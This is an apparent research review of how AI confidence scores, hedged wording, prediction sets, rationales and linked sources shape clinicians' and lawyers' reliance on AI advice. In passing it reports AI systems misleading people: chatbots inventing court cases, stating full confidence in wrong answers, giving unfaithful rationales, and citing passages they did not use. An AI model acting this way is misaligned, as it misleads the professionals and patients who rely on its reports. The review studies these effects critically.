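A Danish trial, NCT07402668, compares simpler displays. Clinical Trials Finder's *Does AI Make Clinicians More Appropriately Confident?* describes a plan for 125 doctors to assess the risk of premature birth from written cases and ultrasound images. Some would see a yes-or-no prediction from the AI and others a percentage. The researchers would compare how well the doctors' own confidence matched their accuracy. Syfrah (2026), another site that copies registry entries, lists the trial as completed on 1 June 2026.

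### Hedges in ordinary language

An LLM can express uncertainty in the answer itself, and small differences in wording affect how much people rely on it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) that compared two phrases. "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on an LLM's wrong answers more than "there is an uncertainty, but..." did.

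One possible reason is that "I'm not sure" refers to the answer, while "there is an uncertainty" could refer to the subject. For example, a lawyer who reads that there is uncertainty about a filing deadline could reasonably conclude that courts disagree about it, when the LLM has only failed to find a clear rule. None of these experiments tested whether lawyers read the phrase this way.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that readers overestimated the accuracy of LLM answers that came with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, readers became better at judging which answers were right.

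That remedy depends on a good confidence figure. The models in the medical exam test described earlier typically rated their confidence at 90 or above, so an LLM that hedged only below 80 would almost never hedge.

### Highlighting the doubtful parts

A single confidence score for a whole LLM answer may not show which part is wrong. An answer about a drug may be right about what it treats but wrong about the dose, so marking the dose as uncertain seems better. Villavicencio and colleagues tested this with 192 lay people. Each read eight answers, half of them wrong, to difficult medical questions and decided whether to agree. Before deciding, they could follow links in the answer or search the web.

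A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty information. Each of the others saw one of these displays:

- a bar with a single uncertainty score for the whole answer;
- a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score for each;
- the answer with uncertain words shaded red, and darker shades for greater uncertainty.

Shading the words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% of cases with no display to 73.0%. The increase did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, so the shading did not make people more selective. Some participants said the shading helped them decide what to check, but it may also have made the unshaded words look as if someone had already checked them.

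The diagram did not make people agree more, but they checked less. They clicked on a link for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without any display, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They were also less confident in their own answers. One participant said checking seemed unnecessary because the tool had summarised all the key information. That reasoning is risky because the diagram came from an LLM and was not an independent source.

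None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which was 65.7% without uncertainty information and between 61.7% and 64.8% with it. The questions were hard, and one participant who checked carefully still got only half of them right. The shading was based on token probabilities, while the bar and diagram were based on the LLM's own statements about its confidence. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people would respond differently to the same figures in another format.

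Token probabilities are a poor basis for shading words by confidence. A model may split its probability between "often" and "usually", which turns a harmless word red, and then assign a high probability to the wrong dose. The reader will check the harmless word instead of the dose.

### Prediction sets

A prediction set gives the user alternatives to consider, and its length shows how unsure the AI is. To separate these effects, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues tested 450 lay people on three tasks, such as identifying the emotion in an online comment, in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024). A third of the participants had no help. Another third always saw the AI's three most likely answers. The rest saw a conformal prediction set, which had one answer when the AI was sure and more when it wasn't. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often.

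People were more accurate with sets of varying length than with fixed lists of three answers on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time with varying sets and 55.4% with fixed lists. When the researchers lengthened the varying sets from an average of 2.49 to 2.77 answers, without changing the stated chance that a set contained the right answer, accuracy fell to 56.9%.

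The varying sets helped most when they contained only one answer, which is just a recommendation with a sign that the AI is sure. The experiment had no group that saw a single recommendation each time, so it cannot show that sets work better than the AI's best answer with a percentage beside it. On the emotion task, the AI's best answer was right 67.2% of the time, so people would have done better copying it than they did with any of the sets.

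Participants could also choose an answer outside the set. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez compared this freedom with a strict version in which people had to choose from the set. People sorting images did better with the strict version. On average, they seem to have lost more by choosing outside sets that contained the right answer than they gained by choosing outside sets that didn't.

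The strict version can still harm individual patients. Suppose the sets contain the right diagnosis for 900 patients out of 1,000. A doctor who must choose from the set will be wrong about the other 100, including perhaps 30 she would have diagnosed correctly without the AI. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, developed a way to keep such harm below a chosen rate, and found that doing so can reduce overall accuracy. A hospital is unlikely to forbid doctors from recording other diagnoses, but a drop-down menu that offers only the AI's suggestions would have much the same effect.

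### Sets that help some groups more than others

Separate thresholds make a prediction set's guarantee hold for each group of patients, but they may make the results less fair. Suppose the AI is better at diagnosing group A than group B. With one threshold, the sets contain the right answer for 95% of group A and 85% of group B. To bring both to 90%, the developers must shorten the sets for group A and lengthen them for group B. Since people do better with short sets, this benefits group A more, even though the AI already worked better for that group.

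*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested this prediction on lay people in three tasks. It measured how much the sets improved accuracy for each group in the data, and defined unfairness as the largest difference between groups. For example, if accuracy rose by 10 points for one group and 3 for another, the unfairness would be 7 points. Sets with one threshold helped some groups more than others, and equalising the guarantee across groups widened the difference.

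The researchers recommend making the sets about equally long for every group instead. But in the example, that could leave group B with sets that omit the right diagnosis more often. This drawback is acceptable if doctors readily consider diagnoses outside the set, but serious if they treat the set as complete.

Prediction sets also have a more basic problem. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is unclear how a guarantee about containing the right answer relates to what a decision maker wants to achieve. In the earlier example, the prediction set met its guarantee but left out a blood clot in the lung, which had a 12% chance. A doctor with an action threshold of 10% should treat for the clot, so it was the diagnosis she most needed to see. A plain list of percentages would have shown it.

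### Answers that are confidently wrong

All of these displays rely on the AI being less sure when it is wrong. If a perfectly calibrated AI marks 1,000 answers as 95% certain, about 50 of them will be wrong, and the score cannot show which ones because it is the same for all 1,000. GPT-4o's token probabilities separated right from wrong answers quite well, but 13% of the wrong answers still scored above the best cut-off.

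Changing the format does not help when the AI is confidently wrong, because each format presents the same underlying estimate. The frequency might be 99 in 100, the interval narrow and the wording free of hedges. There will be little or no red shading, and the prediction set may contain only one answer, which is wrong.

Confidence scores may make these errors harder to catch, because people check confident answers less. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors, 20 of them with high confidence. Without scores, a doctor checks all answers equally and catches half of the errors, so 50 remain, including 10 confident ones. With scores, she concentrates on the less confident answers and catches 60 of the 80 errors there, but only 2 of the 20 confident ones. The number of errors that reach patients falls from 50 to 38, but the number of confident errors among them rises from 10 to 18.

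In a small study by Wang and colleagues, five medical experts looked at nine images of blood cells, each with an AI's classification and uncertainty score. Three classifications were right with low uncertainty, three were wrong with high uncertainty and three were wrong with low uncertainty. The experts agreed with a wrong classification in 12 of 30 responses. These included both confident errors and errors the AI had flagged as uncertain. The study cannot show whether the scores helped, because it had so few participants and no comparison group without scores.

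The researchers then showed the experts which features of the cell had made the AI uncertain. For the confidently wrong classifications, this had mixed effects, and in four responses the expert became more confident in the AI's wrong answer. In all four, the expert said that the explanation matched their own reasons for being unsure.

To catch a confident error, the user needs evidence beyond the score, such as another test, the original source or the AI's record on similar past cases. Meta AI rated its confidence 10 out of 10 on the question about the 2018 amendment, but the courts had recalled a ruling on the point. However that rating was displayed, a lawyer would have had to look up the case to learn about the recall.

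## Plain-language rationales and other explanations

A rationale is a plain-language account of why an AI gave its answer. Unlike a confidence score, it gives a professional something to check against the case, but it can also make a wrong answer more believable. Suppose an AI wrongly diagnoses pneumonia and explains that the patient has a fever, a shadow on the lung and no history of heart failure. A doctor who treated her for heart failure last year will see that something is wrong, but one who has never met her may find the diagnosis more convincing because it came with three reasons.

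The same rationale can therefore help one reader notice an error and make another more likely to accept it. The experiments that tested which effect is stronger come from medicine, and none included lawyers or judges.

### What a convincing rationale proves

An AI's rationale is evidence for its answer only if its wrong answers tend to come with less convincing rationales. LLMs write fluently whether they are right or wrong, so whether the rationales for wrong answers seem less convincing depends mostly on how well the reader can spot flaws.

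Bayes' rule shows how much this ability matters. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time. A lay reader finds its rationale convincing for 95% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. An expert is convinced just as often when the answer is right, but only 50% of the time when it is wrong.

| Reader | Chance that the answer is right if the rationale convinces her | Chance that it is right if the rationale doesn't convince her |
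|---|---|---|
| Lay reader | 81% | 67% |
| Expert | 88% | 29% |

A convincing rationale should raise the lay reader's confidence in the answer only from 80% to 81%. If her confidence rises much further, it is higher than the rationale justifies. The expert learns most when a rationale doesn't convince her, because the answer is then probably wrong.

### Rationales for lay people

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 lay people to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without an AI's help. The AI was right about ten of them and wrong about two. Participants saw one of four displays:

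- the AI's diagnosis and its confidence, with no explanation;
- a heat map of the areas in the photograph that contributed to the diagnosis;
- three similar photographs with the same diagnosis;
- a rationale written by an LLM.

The table shows how much the participants' accuracy changed with each display, in percentage points.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
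| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| LLM rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. People seem to have followed the AI more often when it gave reasons, without getting better at judging when to follow it. *Nature Medicine* published the final version of the study on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), which covers that version, gives the same gain of 13.4 points and losses of 21.1 and 14.6 points.

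The rationale has the best overall result only because the AI was right so often. Compared with the plain diagnosis, it added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong. If p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, the rationale is the better display when

4.8 × p > 6.5 × (1 − p)

This is true when p is above about 58%, assuming people react the same way to a less accurate AI. The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad, which they aren't. Most of the improvement came from harmless moles, which participants recognised about 11 points more often with the AI's help. Someone who believes a rationale that a melanoma is harmless may not see a doctor until the cancer has spread.

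The differences between the displays are less certain than they appear in the table. The displays' overall results did not differ significantly. When the AI was wrong, the extra harm from the rationale was 4.8 points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3).

Poor rationales worked surprisingly well. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for accuracy and usefulness. Among those they rated low quality, correct advice with a rationale beat correct advice with a heat map by about 12 points and with similar photographs by about 9. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT account by Zewe, reports that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. A vague reason is harder to contradict, since almost any mole has a border that someone could call slightly irregular.

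The rationales rarely described features that weren't there. One photograph showed a dysplastic naevus, a mole that looks unusual but is benign. The AI classed it as melanoma, and the rationale correctly stated that one half of the mole did not match the other. Participants had learned in a tutorial that asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but they did not know how often harmless moles are asymmetrical too.

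Xu and colleagues suggest that prose persuades because it is easy to follow. Readers have to interpret a heat map or carefully compare similar photographs, while a rationale gives them a complete story. A rationale may also change what people see, because someone who has just read "irregular border" will look for irregularity. The experiment did not test these two possibilities separately.

### Why physicians seemed to resist

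Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task. The physicians looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions, without any information about the patient, and typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each. On average, the AI was correct on 79% of the photographs.

With the AI's help, the accuracy of the physicians' first diagnoses from photographs rose by about 21 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy barely changed, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own expertise and resisted the AI's errors.

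But the physicians' accuracy without the AI was only 11.5%, so they had few right answers to lose. They judged about 380 photographs on which the AI was wrong. If they were as accurate on those as on the rest, they started with about 44 right answers, or 11 for each of the four displays. Lay people started at about 70%, so their accuracy could fall much further.

Measuring over-reliance by the drop in accuracy also misses some cases. Suppose a physician first writes "eczema", the AI wrongly suggests "psoriasis", and she changes her answer to match. If the patient has Lyme disease, both her answers were wrong, so her accuracy hasn't changed even though she followed wrong advice. To measure resistance to wrong advice, researchers would need to report how often the physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

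The study's measure of deference has a similar problem. It counts a participant as deferential if all her right answers were on photographs where the AI was also right. If the AI was wrong on two photographs, a physician who never looked at its advice and had an 11.5% chance of getting each photograph right would have a 78% chance of missing both. The measure would then count her as deferential.

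Xu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of expertise from that of task difficulty by giving the same photographs to 320 medical students. The students deferred to the AI more than the physicians did, which fits the idea that knowledge protects people. But students who know less would also get fewer photographs right when the AI is wrong, even if they ignored it, so the comparison supports the idea only weakly.

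The physicians' accuracy improved no more with rationales than with the diagnosis alone. It rose by 17.7 points with a rationale and 25.8 points without any explanation, although this difference could be due to chance. However, their confidence rose significantly with rationales and heat maps, but not with the other two displays.

More encouragingly, confidence matched accuracy better among physicians who saw rationales, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without the AI. Xu and colleagues suggest that the physicians were wary of the rationales and therefore thought harder. The reported p-value implies that the 0.49 correlation comes from only about 26 physicians.

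In Zewe's article, the lead author says that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, whereas lay people use the explanation to form an opinion. That is plausible for doctors who know the condition, but most of the physicians' first diagnoses in this experiment were wrong, so they often had no correct diagnosis to compare with the AI's.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

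Radiologists did better with rationales in Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. The experiment gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan, for a total of 2,020 assessments. The radiologists typed a diagnosis for each case. One group had no AI, and the other three saw different kinds of output from GPT-4:

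- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation;
- a list of the five most likely diagnoses, with a short justification for each;
- step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in its answers. The last column of the table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's when GPT-4 was wrong. Where GPT-4 gave a list of five diagnoses, the first counts as its diagnosis.

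| Output | Average length | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 209 words | 65% (first item) | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2 points). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped the radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors.

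But GPT-4 itself was more accurate when it reasoned step by step, getting one more case right out of 20 than when it gave a single diagnosis. The radiologists matched about nine in ten of its correct diagnoses, so that one case could have raised their accuracy by up to 4.5 points, more than half of the 7.2-point advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the single diagnosis.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this effect in two ways. First, they ran a regression that controlled for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The odds of a radiologist making the right diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the single diagnosis. Second, they looked only at cases where GPT-4's output was equally correct in all three formats. In those cases, the radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list,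 89.6% with the single diagnosis and 77.6% without AI. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage.

This second test is a fairer comparison but weaker evidence. The reported percentages suggest it used only eight cases, and accuracy was already around 90%, which left little room for one format to outperform another. The test doesn't show whether the reasoning helped beyond making GPT-4 more accurate.

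The last column of the table is harder to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed about as many wrong diagnoses as colleagues who saw a diagnosis with almost no explanation. They should have followed fewer if the reasoning had helped them spot errors. They did much better than those who saw the list, but that difference may have more to do with the list than with the reasoning. GPT-4's list contained the right diagnosis in 80% of cases and put it first in 65%, and the radiologists often chose the first item even when it was wrong.

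Radiologists also seem to have paid little attention to whether the reasoning was sound. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, they gave the same diagnosis 90.8% of the time if its step-by-step reasoning was correct and 94.0% if it contained errors. They may have recognised the diagnosis and skimmed the rest, which would be a sensible way to save time but isn't the critical reading that the researchers propose.

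Reading time and length could also matter. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for time taken and for the length of both GPT-4's output and the radiologists' answers, the gain from step-by-step reasoning over no AI shrank from 12.2 points to 4.6. But this adjustment may remove part of a real benefit, because a good explanation can work by making people spend longer on a case.

### Explanations on the image

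Software can also explain a diagnosis by marking the image. In 2022, 220 US physicians each read eight chest X-rays with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Half the experiment's conditions explained the individual diagnosis with boxes around the suspicious areas. The others showed a typical X-ray of the proposed diagnosis beside the patient's, with a note that the AI worked by comparing images.

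When the advice was right, physicians gave the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with the comparison image. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference too small to interpret. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind was better than none.

Boxes also made physicians faster to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. A box points to something that looks like evidence, and a physician who sees a shadow inside it may accept the advice without considering whether the shadow means pneumonia or something else.

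The researchers gave the advice a random confidence figure between 65% and 94%. Among physicians who received correct advice, radiologists did better with boxes than with the comparison image only when the stated confidence was low, while internal and emergency medicine doctors did so only when it was high. This may be because non-specialists were impressed by high confidence and a precise box, while radiologists distrusted advice that came with low confidence and only a comparison image. The effect of an explanation can therefore depend on the confidence figure shown with it, even when that figure is random.

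Developers also hope that explanations will expose a biased model. A heat map might show that a skin-cancer model is responding to a ruler in the photograph instead of the mole, so a dermatologist would know to ignore its answer. *An Exploratory Study*, which tested LLMs on urology images, cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians' accuracy fell significantly when they used an AI deliberately biased against groups such as elderly or obese patients.

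A heat map can prevent harm from a biased model only if the bias causes it to highlight an area that the clinician recognises as irrelevant. A model that overestimates the risk of pneumonia in older patients may still highlight the lungs. The clinician would see a sensible explanation for each patient, and the bias would become apparent only if someone compared the model's error rates across age groups.

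Correcting bias in the model avoids relying on clinicians to notice it. Xu and colleagues trained their melanoma model to perform similarly on light and dark skin. The gap in accuracy between the two was 2.1 percentage points, compared with 9.1 for a model with ordinary training. When lay people used the AI, the gap in their accuracy also fell, from about 3 points to under 2.

### Reasons that played no part in the answer

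A rationale is faithful if it describes what led the model to its answer. The rationales in the melanoma experiment could be faithful only by coincidence, because the model that wrote them had no access to the calculations behind the diagnosis. A classifier made the diagnosis, and the researchers asked GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, to explain it without making its own. When the classifier was wrong, GPT-4V wrote reasons for the wrong answer.

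A single LLM that writes both the answer and the reasons can have the same problem. If the answer comes first, the reasons can't have influenced it, and the model is just continuing a text that already contains a conclusion. If the reasoning comes first, it can affect the answer, because an LLM computes each new token from the text before it. But the answer can also depend on things the reasoning leaves out.

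GPT-4 sometimes gave the radiologists a correct diagnosis after faulty step-by-step reasoning, which suggests that the errors did not determine the answer. Spitzer and colleagues did not directly test whether the explanations were faithful to the model's actual reasoning, but they warn that other research has found explanations to be unfaithful and therefore of little help in verifying that reasoning.

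One way to test a rationale is to change the fact it relies on. Suppose an LLM says it diagnosed pneumonia mainly because of the patient's fever. If someone deletes the fever from the record and the LLM gives the same diagnosis with the same confidence, the fever probably wasn't the main reason. A doctor rarely has time for this, but a developer could run the test on thousands of cases.

Heat maps can be unreliable even though they come from the model's own calculations. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a review of diagnostic methods, warns that some of these maps change substantially after tiny changes to the image. Others highlight a broad region instead of a precise feature. Even a stable map shows only which area influenced the result. If it highlights a whole mole, the dermatologist can't tell whether the colour, the border or a hair across it was decisive.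 *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review of skin imaging, notes more generally that explanations don't prove that a model reached its result for a clinically valid reason.

An unfaithful rationale can still be useful if its claims are easy to check. A dermatologist can look at the mole and see whether the border is irregular, whether or not the classifier used that feature. But she can't treat the rationale as evidence that the classifier works sensibly, or expect it to use the same reasons for the next patient.

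An explanation's faithfulness to how the model reached its answer may matter less for some legal questions, because sound legal reasons can establish the answer by themselves. Suppose a chatbot says that a claim is out of time because the accident happened four years ago, the limit is three years and nobody has filed a claim. If each of those statements is correct and no exception applies, the claim is out of time, however the chatbot arrived at its answer. An irregular border on a skin lesion, by contrast, makes melanoma more likely but doesn't establish the diagnosis.

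The lawyer must still find out whether an exception applies. If the client was a child at the time of the accident, the three years may have started later, and the conclusion could be wrong even though every sentence in the rationale is true. She can check the statements in the rationale, but she will notice an omission only if she already knows the rule or looks it up. The mammography readers had a similar difficulty with cancers that the AI had left unmarked.

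### More trust without more accuracy

Clinicians generally like explanations. *Ethical Responsibility in Medical AI*, a review of the ethics literature, reports that several studies found greater trust in and acceptance of AI recommendations when the AI explained them. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* describes an experiment on treating sepsis in which clinicians rated the AI as more useful when it showed the features behind its recommendation, and said it gave them more confidence.

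Greater trust in an AI is an improvement only if people follow more of its right advice without a similar increase in how much of its wrong advice they follow. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists trusted an AI more, and were more confident in their own diagnoses, when it explained its answers. Xu and colleagues cite this experiment as one in which explanations did not significantly change diagnostic performance.

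*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, reports a similar result from a test of 35 neurosurgeons. They read 25 brain scans first without AI, then with an AI's prediction, and then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Since the heat map always came last, that small gain could have come from another look at the scan.

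People can also rate different kinds of AI output as equally helpful even when the outputs affect their decisions differently. Radiologists found GPT-4's three kinds of output about equally helpful, although the gains in accuracy ranged from 2.5 to 12.2 points. The physicians who read chest X-rays found boxes and comparison images about equally useful as additions to the advice, but they were more accurate with boxes when the advice was right.

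Few studies measure those decisions well. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of the studies it reviewed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated heat maps highly for trust and clarity, but it did not test whether the heat maps changed their diagnoses. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites a review of 37 studies of explanations for skin-cancer images, only three of which examined the effect on people's performance or confidence.

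Explanations improved experts' accuracy in at least one study. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* scored 76 dermatologists by averaging the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles that they classified correctly. Their mean score was 79.9% with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when the AI also explained them. The difference was statistically significant, but while 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The average gain of 2.8 points could come from catching more of the AI's errors, accepting more of its correct answers, or both.

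## Linked sources and the work of checking them

A dermatologist can compare an AI's rationale with her patient, but she can't tell from the rationale whether a guideline recommends the treatment. A link to the guideline lets her check. The guideline is also better evidence than the rationale because the AI didn't write it. But the AI chose which guideline to link, and the link protects the patient only if the dermatologist reads the guideline and notices when it doesn't fit the answer.

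### How an answer gets its sources

An LLM working from memory writes a citation as it writes everything else, by predicting likely words, so it can produce a plausible title for a paper that doesn't exist. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives the model real documents to work from. CORA, the dermatology system that Chanda and colleagues built, does this in five steps:

1. Developers cut guidelines, a textbook and case reports into passages and convert each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
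2. For each question, the software finds the 50 passages whose numbers are closest to the question's.
3. An LLM judges whether these passages contain enough to answer the question. If they don't, it rewrites the search and tries again, up to three rounds in all.
4. Another model ranks the passages and sends the best ten to the LLM that will write the answer.
5. That LLM has instructions to answer only from the ten passages and to list the ones it used.

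The last step is the weak point, because nothing guarantees that the LLM will follow its instructions. It can answer from its training data and then list passages on the same subject. Like a rationale, the list is text that the LLM generated, and it may not show what led to the answer.

Retrieval can make answers more accurate, especially for weaker models. On multiple-choice dermatology questions, it raised Gemma 3's accuracy from 76.9% to 85.5%, but GPT-5's only from 92.7% to 93.0%. Both gained more on questions from case reports published after their training, with Gemma 3 rising from 37.5% to 60.2% and GPT-5 from 77.1% to 80.5%. However, these figures cover only the questions for which CORA classified the retrieved evidence as sufficient, fewer than half of each set. In ordinary use, doctors might often ask questions that the library lacks the evidence to answer.

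### Three ways a citation can fail

The source may not exist, as with the court cases that chatbots have invented for lawyers (covered in a later section). Retrieval largely prevents this error because the software can check that every listed passage is in its library.

A real source may also fail to support the claim it is cited for. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, describes a test called SourceCheckup, in which some validly linked sources did not fully support an LLM's medical answers, even when the LLM used retrieval. In the CORA study, physicians judged that 60.6% of the cited passages supported the answers that cited them.

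The third failure is a source that appears to support a wrong claim. The passage may discuss the right disease and drug but lack the fact that settles the question. Or it may state the claim outright but be out of date or apply to different patients. An old guideline can clearly support a wrong answer, although Chanda and colleagues write that no source could truly have supported CORA's wrong answers. A reader can discover an invented source with a quick search and an irrelevant one by reading it, but carefully reading a source of this third kind may leave her more convinced of the error.

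Citations can also reassure people who haven't read them. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which lay people reported more trust in LLM answers with citations, even when the citations were random. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study in the United States and the Netherlands, physicians described checking an LLM's references to assure themselves of its accuracy. The more errors such a check can find, the more it should reassure them.

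### What physicians did with CORA's citations

The CORA study offers the best evidence on this. In it, 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions in total. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage had enough information to support that answer, and kept or changed their own. The researchers asked them to rate support separately from whether they thought CORA was right.

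The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Thirty-seven physicians improved, 8 stayed the same and 1 got worse. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians would have done better by copying it.

Every physician saw citations, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from them rather than from the answers alone. It also had no group that reconsidered their answers without help. Reconsidering alone doesn't seem to have done much, though, because all 110 corrections came when CORA was right, and physicians made none in the 44 decisions where they and CORA both started out wrong. Wrong advice can't explain all of the harm either, because in 6 of the 23 cases where a physician abandoned a right answer, CORA had agreed with that answer.

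The table covers the decisions in which either the physician or CORA, but not both, was right at first. It divides them by whether the physician thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer.

| What the physician did | Saw a supportive citation | Saw no supportive citation |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept her own right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

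Physicians who saw support for a wrong answer gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 cases for those who saw no support.

CORA's answers were more often right when physicians thought the cited passages supported them. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions, and a majority saw support for CORA's answer to 154 of them. CORA was right on 143 of these (92.9%), compared with 25 of the other 38 (65.8%). But 11 of the 24 wrong answers had a citation that most raters considered supportive, so anyone who judged the passages as these physicians did would miss nearly half of CORA's errors.

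The physicians also gave apparent support more weight than it deserved. In the disagreements in the table, CORA was right 84% of the time when the physician saw support and 67% of the time when she didn't, but physicians accepted its advice in 75% of the first group and only 25% of the second. Their 92% resistance to unsupported wrong advice is therefore less impressive than it looks, since they also rejected most of the unsupported advice that was right. Across the whole table, they missed 61 right answers by rejecting right advice and lost 17 by accepting wrong advice. Those 17 may still matter more, because in each case the patient would have been better off if the doctor hadn't used the software.

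It is less certain that the citations caused this behaviour, because the researchers did not randomise how supportive they were. A physician who doubts her own answer may be more likely both to see support in a passage and to switch. Some questions may also have had a wrong option so close to the right one that the same passage seemed to fit both. The figures of 34.8% and 92.0% come from only 23 and 25 decisions, with 95% confidence intervals of 17.2% to 52.6% and 79.2% to 100%. The difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. To find the cause, Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that shows both right and wrong answers with passages that support them, passages that only match the topic, passages that contradict them, or no passages.

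### Checking one claim at a time

A long answer may contain one false claim among several true ones, and a list of sources at the end doesn't show which source belongs to which claim. Atomic fact-checking divides the answer into the smallest claims that make sense by themselves, such as "Trastuzumab is indicated for HER2-positive breast cancer", and links each one to a passage in a guideline.

In *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations*, a randomised trial by Adams, Marx and colleagues (2026), 356 clinicians gave 7,476 trust ratings to an AI's recommendations for treating cancer. Atomic fact-checking raised the proportion who expressed trust from 26.9% to 66.5%. Average trust rose by nearly one standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.94), compared with 0.25 to 0.50 standard deviations for more traditional kinds of transparency.

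These results measure trust, not whether clinicians made better decisions. Suppose clinicians judge 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right, and a new display raises the number they trust from 27 to 67. If the display only makes every recommendation look more reliable, they will trust about 60 right ones instead of 24, and about 7 wrong ones instead of 3. If it helps them find errors, they might trust 66 right ones and only 1 wrong one. The total is 67 in both cases, so a rise in trust doesn't show whether the display helped clinicians check the recommendations or just persuaded them.

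How well the software itself finds errors therefore matters a great deal. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), who include several of the same researchers, measured this in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*. Their system writes an answer and splits it into claims, typically seven. It searches the guidelines again for each claim, and an LLM marks the claim true or false. The system rewrites the false claims, checks them again up to three times and then corrects the answer. In the main tests, GPT-4o did all the writing and checking.

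The hardest test used 40 real cases from a tumour board, a meeting where specialists decide how to treat patients with cancer. Fact-checking improved the answer in 50% of these cases and made it worse in 7.5%. It caught between 47% and 78% of false claims on three other sets of questions, but only 46% on the tumour board cases, where the other 54% of false claims would be marked as true. If the display then linked each of them to a guideline passage, it would produce the kind of citation that seems to have misled physicians using CORA.

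The links can also be wrong. When the researchers had GPT-4o pick the guideline passage that best matched each claim, its first choice was correct 75% of the time, and the correct passage was among its top three 91.9% of the time. A clinician who sees only the first choice will sometimes read the wrong passage and may reject a true claim.

As with a rationale in which every sentence is true, checking each claim separately also can't reveal what the answer leaves out.

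### Why people check when checking is easy

Even an accurate link doesn't help if the doctor doesn't follow it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, a trade-off similar to the rule for checking in the section on combining judgements. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

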